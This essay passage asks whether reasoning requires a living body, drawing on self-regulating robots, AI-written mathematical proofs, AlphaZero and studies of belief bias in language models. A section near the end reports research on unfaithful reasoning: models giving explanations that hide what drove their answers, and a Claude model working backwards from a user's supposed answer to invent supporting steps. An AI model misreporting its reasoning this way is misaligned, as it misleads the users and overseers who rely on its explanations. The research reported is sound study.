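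On the usual view, a robot built to preserve its owner has only purposes derived from the owner's. Dennett compares this with Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. If a thing that exists to preserve something else can't have purposes of its own, then people can't either. But if people do have their own purposes despite this history, the robot might too.

A defender of intrinsic purposes can reply that purposes begin with the organism. The owner had a purpose in building the robot, but genes had no purpose in building a person, so there was nothing for the person's purposes to derive from.

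This seems right about genes, but it doesn't show that a designed thing can't have purposes of its own. Parents may have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, but the child's ambition to be a dancer is still the child's. And if the sleeper dies in the tenth year and the robot goes on finding energy and avoiding danger for another 390 years, it is no longer serving anyone else's purpose.

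The defender could compare the robot to a clock, which also keeps ticking after its owner dies, but a clock, unlike the robot, doesn't change its plans or acquire new goals. A stronger objection is that the robot, unlike a person, doesn't produce its own parts. Over four centuries, though, it might have to make replacements for most of them, and would then begin to resemble an artificial organism. This objection therefore depends on how the robot works now, not on the fact that someone built it for a purpose.

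### Machines that look after themselves

In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man also proposed building robots that could be harmed, so that they would have something to protect. The robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors and would have to keep their own condition within safe limits, much as a human body regulates its temperature. Damasio and Man thought such a machine might have something like feelings, and that its decisions might then matter to it.

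Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, shows how a program that learns from rewards could take account of its own condition:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c_H$$

Here *r*ₜ is the total reward at a given time and *r*_task is the reward for doing the task. The penalty *c*_H measures how far the machine's condition, such as its temperature or battery charge, is outside a safe range, and λ is the weight given to this penalty.

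Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, but the journey would leave its battery at 5%, and the safe range starts at 20%. If each percentage point below 20 deducts 1 point and λ, the weight on this penalty, is 1, the delivery is worth 10 − 15 = −5 points, so the robot should recharge first. If the parcel were worth 20 points, the robot would set off anyway. If an engineer changed λ to 0, the penalty would no longer count, and the robot would run its battery flat for any parcel.

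Candia-Rivera hopes this arrangement can prevent success at a task from outweighing serious damage to the machine, but the example of the parcel worth 20 points shows that subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this. Candia-Rivera also accepts that today's robots pursue their goals without genuine concern.

People didn't choose how much hunger bothers them either, since natural selection largely determined that. But a starving person's body is breaking down, whatever numbers anyone uses to describe it. A soft robot's skin could physically tear too, so Man and Damasio's robots would come closer to having needs than a program that only tracks its battery level.

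It is less clear that bodily needs would make a robot a better reasoner. They would give it a reason to check whether a bridge was safe before crossing it. But a personal stake can also distort judgement, which is why courts don't let judges hear cases that affect their own money. Someone who thinks reasoning depends on bodily needs could answer that a good judge still cares about getting the verdict right. But that concern isn't a bodily need, and many creatures with bodily needs, from bacteria to cats, show no sign of anything like it.

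## What the reasoning of machines shows

No present AI system builds and maintains itself, so if even one of them reasons, the claim that reason depends on a living organism is false. Its defenders must therefore deny that these systems reason, however good the results are. Many would add that any reasoning in the results comes from humans, because language models learned from text that people wrote.

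Mathematics is the clearest test, because people can check a proof without knowing who or what produced it.

### A calculation without a shortcut

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof, by one of its Claude models, of a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released its own AI proof later that day. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains them using a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. The determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. If the top row is 1 and 2 and the bottom row is 3 and 4, the determinant is −2 and the permanent is 10.

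In a larger grid, both calculations use every way of picking one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply the numbers in each pick together. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A grid with 13 rows has more than six billion products.

The determinant can be calculated with a shortcut, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. In the small grid, subtracting three times the top row from the bottom row turns 3, 4 into 0, −2, and the determinant is still −2. Repeating this step leaves only zeros below the diagonal, and the determinant is then the product of the numbers on the diagonal. For 13 rows, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, which the same subtraction changes from 10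 to −2.

Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic's model proved that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about this many steps for a grid with *n* rows, where *c* is some fixed positive number:

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

A method is efficient, in Valiant's sense, if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Here the power keeps growing, though very slowly, so for large enough grids the permanent needs more steps than any fixed power allows. OpenAI's result is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Trying out methods could not have settled the question, because there are infinitely many of them.

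### What Lean checks

Both companies also supplied their proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians writing for each other skip steps that a reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to derive every step from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

According to Lean's manual, a successful check establishes that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. If someone accidentally defined "method" in a way that left out multiplication, it would be easy to prove that no method calculates the permanent, and Lean would accept the proof. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, though not the whole proof. The manual also recommends using several independently written kernels to check AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed,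 in case one kernel has a bug.

As Husserl argued, an inference's validity does not depend on who makes it, so defenders of the dependence claim can accept the proof and still deny that reasoning produced it. They might compare the model to natural selection, which produced eyes without understanding optics, since the model may just have made many attempts and a checker kept the one that worked.

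The model can't have looked up the proof, because nobody had proved the conjecture before. Blind trial alone would not have found it either. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, NDTV reports, and if each page had 40 lines and each line offered only two choices, there would be about 10^843 possible papers. The model must have favoured steps likely to lead to a proof. Campbell thought human thinking was also guided trial and error, so on his view this description fits a mathematician too.

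Defenders can still point out that Valiant asked the question and that people chose to give it to a model. But reasoning can serve someone else's goal, as a solicitor's does when she defends a client.

### How much came from people?

Reasoning could be second-hand because the ability to reason came from other people, or because the particular argument did. A language model's ability certainly came partly from people, but so did every mathematician's, so it matters more whether its arguments are copies.

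In September 2026, Claude finished a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after working largely on its own for 11 days. The work was impressive, but Andrew Wiles had completed the first proof in 1994.

A result from May 2026 was more original. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled square grid. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that an OpenAI model disproved this by finding better arrangements, which gain roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The model used decades-old tools from algebraic number theory that the mathematicians involved had thought far-fetched for this problem.

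According to the mathematician Thomas Bloom, people had missed the solution because finding it required someone to spend a long time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving his grid into other number systems and know a specialised theory well enough to do it. Bloom credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as wide technical knowledge. On this account, the model combined known ideas in a new way, as mathematicians often do.

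The two proofs of Valiant's conjecture also combine old and new methods. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both seem to compress the calculation in some difficult way and then use diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite decimal. Given any list, he constructed a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

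OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, seems to depart further from human work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints can be extremely hard even for someone who will accept a poor approximation. Suppose a teacher has to give every child in a class a coloured hat. For certain pairs of children, a rule matches each colour one child might wear with exactly one colour for the other.

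If the teacher can satisfy all the rules, finding a way to do so is easy. For each group of children linked by rules, the teacher tries each colour for one child, and the rules then determine the colours of the others. But suppose the teacher can satisfy only 99% of the rules. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all experts assume, the conjecture implies that, with enough colours, no efficient method can reliably tell such a class from one where the teacher can't satisfy even 1% of the rules.

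Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper on the night of its release. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "some alien craziness". A code here is a way of rewriting information so that someone can test it by looking at only a few places. Researchers had expected to use codes they already knew, such as the long code, which records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a message.

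She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without help from AI, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. Aaronson added that apparently no human understood it yet, although it had a Lean certificate. Mercier and Sperber think people reason mainly to exchange arguments with others. By that standard the paper failed, because it did not satisfy the reader best prepared to follow it. This suggests that finding a valid argument and making it persuasive are separate abilities, even if they evolved together in humans.

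The new code is good evidence that the argument was not a copy. A defender of the dependence claim could reply that the model still needed concepts and notation that people had developed. But a person would also need that education to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, and the claim is not about depending on others for education.

### Learning without human examples

Engineers can also test how much a machine needs to learn from people by giving it no human examples. In 2017 the company DeepMind did this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. It began by playing against itself almost at random. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search used these estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the results of the search and the actual outcomes of the games.

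After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, so it didn't win simply by searching faster.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's network and found that it had learned to represent many things human chess players pay attention to, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have copied these ideas. It and human players probably arrived at similar ideas because they were playing the same game, just as Lorenz's rats and humans deal with the same space.

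So a system can resemble people without having learned from them. Defenders can answer that people still supplied the rules and made checkmate the goal. In Jaeger's terms, chess is a small world, and AlphaZero never had to decide what was worth doing. Defenders can also deny that its search is reasoning, since it doesn't produce beliefs that it could use for anything else. This objection has some force, because AlphaZero can't apply what it learned about attacking a king outside the game.

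Mathematics is much broader than chess, but Lean can check whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapted AlphaZero's method to mathematics, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with a language model trained on human text and practised on problems that people had written, so it depended on people more than AlphaZero did. It shows that a machine can improve its proofs by learning from its own successes and failures, and not only by imitating better mathematicians.

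### Mistakes that look human

If language models learned to reason from people, they might have picked up human mistakes too. One such mistake is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, though a premise and the conclusion are false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

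In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models also reasoned better on arguments like these and on Wason's card task when the right answer was believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later work that found the same bias with a range of other logical rules.

The best models had largely overcome belief bias on simple arguments by the end of 2025. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. But the four most accurate models were right at least 99% of the time, and for them the difference was less than two points.

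The average probably exaggerates the bias of the weaker models. Many of the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. From the totals they give, 64 of the 82 arguments on which logic and belief agreed were invalid, but only 20 of the other 78 were. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second. The model with the largest apparent bias, 46.9 points, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of that gap probably comes from answering "incorrect" too often. This problem doesn't affect the result for the best models, because they got nearly everything right.

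Other researchers have looked inside models for the causes of the bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found reasoning mechanisms that work whatever an argument is about but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. The paper's own solution is to have a model translate each argument into logical symbols and then pass it to a separate program called Prover9, which has no belief bias because it has no information about the things the argument describes.

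Defenders of the dependence claim could respond to these findings by saying that a model is imitating people when it makes human mistakes and is only a calculator like Prover9 when it stops making them. But if both results count against the machine, neither can test their claim.

The resemblance to people has another possible explanation. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied problems such as working out that Leo is taller than Zoe, given that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe. People need several steps for this, but they know immediately that windmills are larger than toasters, even if they have never compared the two.

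In one study, 40 people learned an order of seven items. When tested on those items, people did better the further apart two items were in the order, presumably because a big difference is easy to see. When the items were new and the relations between neighbours were on the screen, people did worse and took longer the further apart two items were, because they had to go through more steps. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same contrast, doing better with greater distance on familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, and worse on the heights of invented people.

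Russin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on ordering problems, without any human text. When a problem reversed an order that a network had seen very often, the network's immediate answers mostly followed the familiar order. With enough intermediate steps, its answers increasingly followed the order given in the problem. A conflict between habit and reasoning can therefore arise without learning from human writing. This suggests that some human errors come from learning by repetition rather than from being alive. It doesn't show that a network would discover how to work in steps by itself, because the researchers trained the networks to do so.

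### Giving reasons and acting on them

A reasoner has to reach a conclusion because of the reasons for it. Language models often write out their steps before answering, but the steps might have nothing to do with the answer. People also justify conclusions they reached in other ways, so doing this sometimes wouldn't show that a model never reasons.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In these cases, something other than the stated reasons affected the answer.

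Researchers at Anthropic found a different kind of mismatch in 2025, when they traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another calculated that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. The calculation was correct, but the explanation seems to have come from text about how people add.

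The same researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it to do internally, along with an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. This is a more serious failure, because the conclusion determined the reasons. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure involving belief bias. Models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility often still wrote logical-looking steps that led to whichever verdict fit their beliefs about the world.

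A more direct test is to change the steps and see what happens to the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The answers often changed on algebra problems, but rarely on easy science questions. This makes sense because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the steps. In the experiments by Russin and colleagues, 18 of 19 language models needed to write more to reach their best accuracy when the two people in a question were further apart in the order, which suggests that the models used the writing to work out the answer.

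Whether a model's written steps produce its answer depends on how hard the problem is. The steps are poor evidence of how a model answered an easy question, but it often needs them to solve a hard one, as people need paper to multiply large numbers. It is hard to believe that a model could have found a 70-page proof without written steps and then invented them afterward.

These experiments help the defender against anyone who treats fluent explanations as proof of reasoning. But they also count against the claim that machines merely give reasons and never act on them, because if that were true, changing the steps should make no difference to the answer. Someone who accepts that the steps affect the answer can still object, with Searle, that the model doesn't understand what the steps mean.

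### What machines do less well

Chess and formal proof have a clear test of success, unlike the ill-defined problems that Jaeger thought machines could not solve. Machines have performed much less consistently on those problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

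The March scores looked like good evidence for Jaeger's view, since working out an unstated goal is close to what he thought an algorithm couldn't do. Eight months later they looked more like evidence of a temporary weakness, which models seemed to be overcoming without a metabolism. Jaeger could reply that the designers had still put a goal in each game for the player to find, and that no one has done this for a human life. That distinction is fair, but it leaves him defending only the narrower claim that machines can't set goals.

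The gap between the two OpenAI scores is also ambiguous. The model may have needed special help, or the standard setup may have kept it from using abilities it had, just as having no paper would lower people's scores on a mathematics exam.

Models have made less progress at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree on 77%. This 60% is weak evidence of ability, because random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

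The same model that solved every game in one version of ARC-AGI-3 therefore did no better than chance at this task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a wider pattern, a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

This is roughly what Jaeger's theory predicts. Experts judge proposals partly by what they think matters, and a system to which nothing matters might have no basis for doing so. But the way engineers train models would also explain the pattern. A program can check millions of attempts at a proof or a game, and training can strengthen whatever led to success. Nobody can do that with research proposals, because finding out whether an idea was good may take years, and experts disagree even then.

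If models have difficulty choosing between research proposals because they lack needs, learning from more judged proposals shouldn't help them much. If they lack feedback instead, they should improve as researchers collect more examples, as they did with proofs. Having needs also can't be enough for this kind of judgement, since everyone has them and most people would choose badly. The experts' advantage probably comes largely from years of seeing which projects worked.
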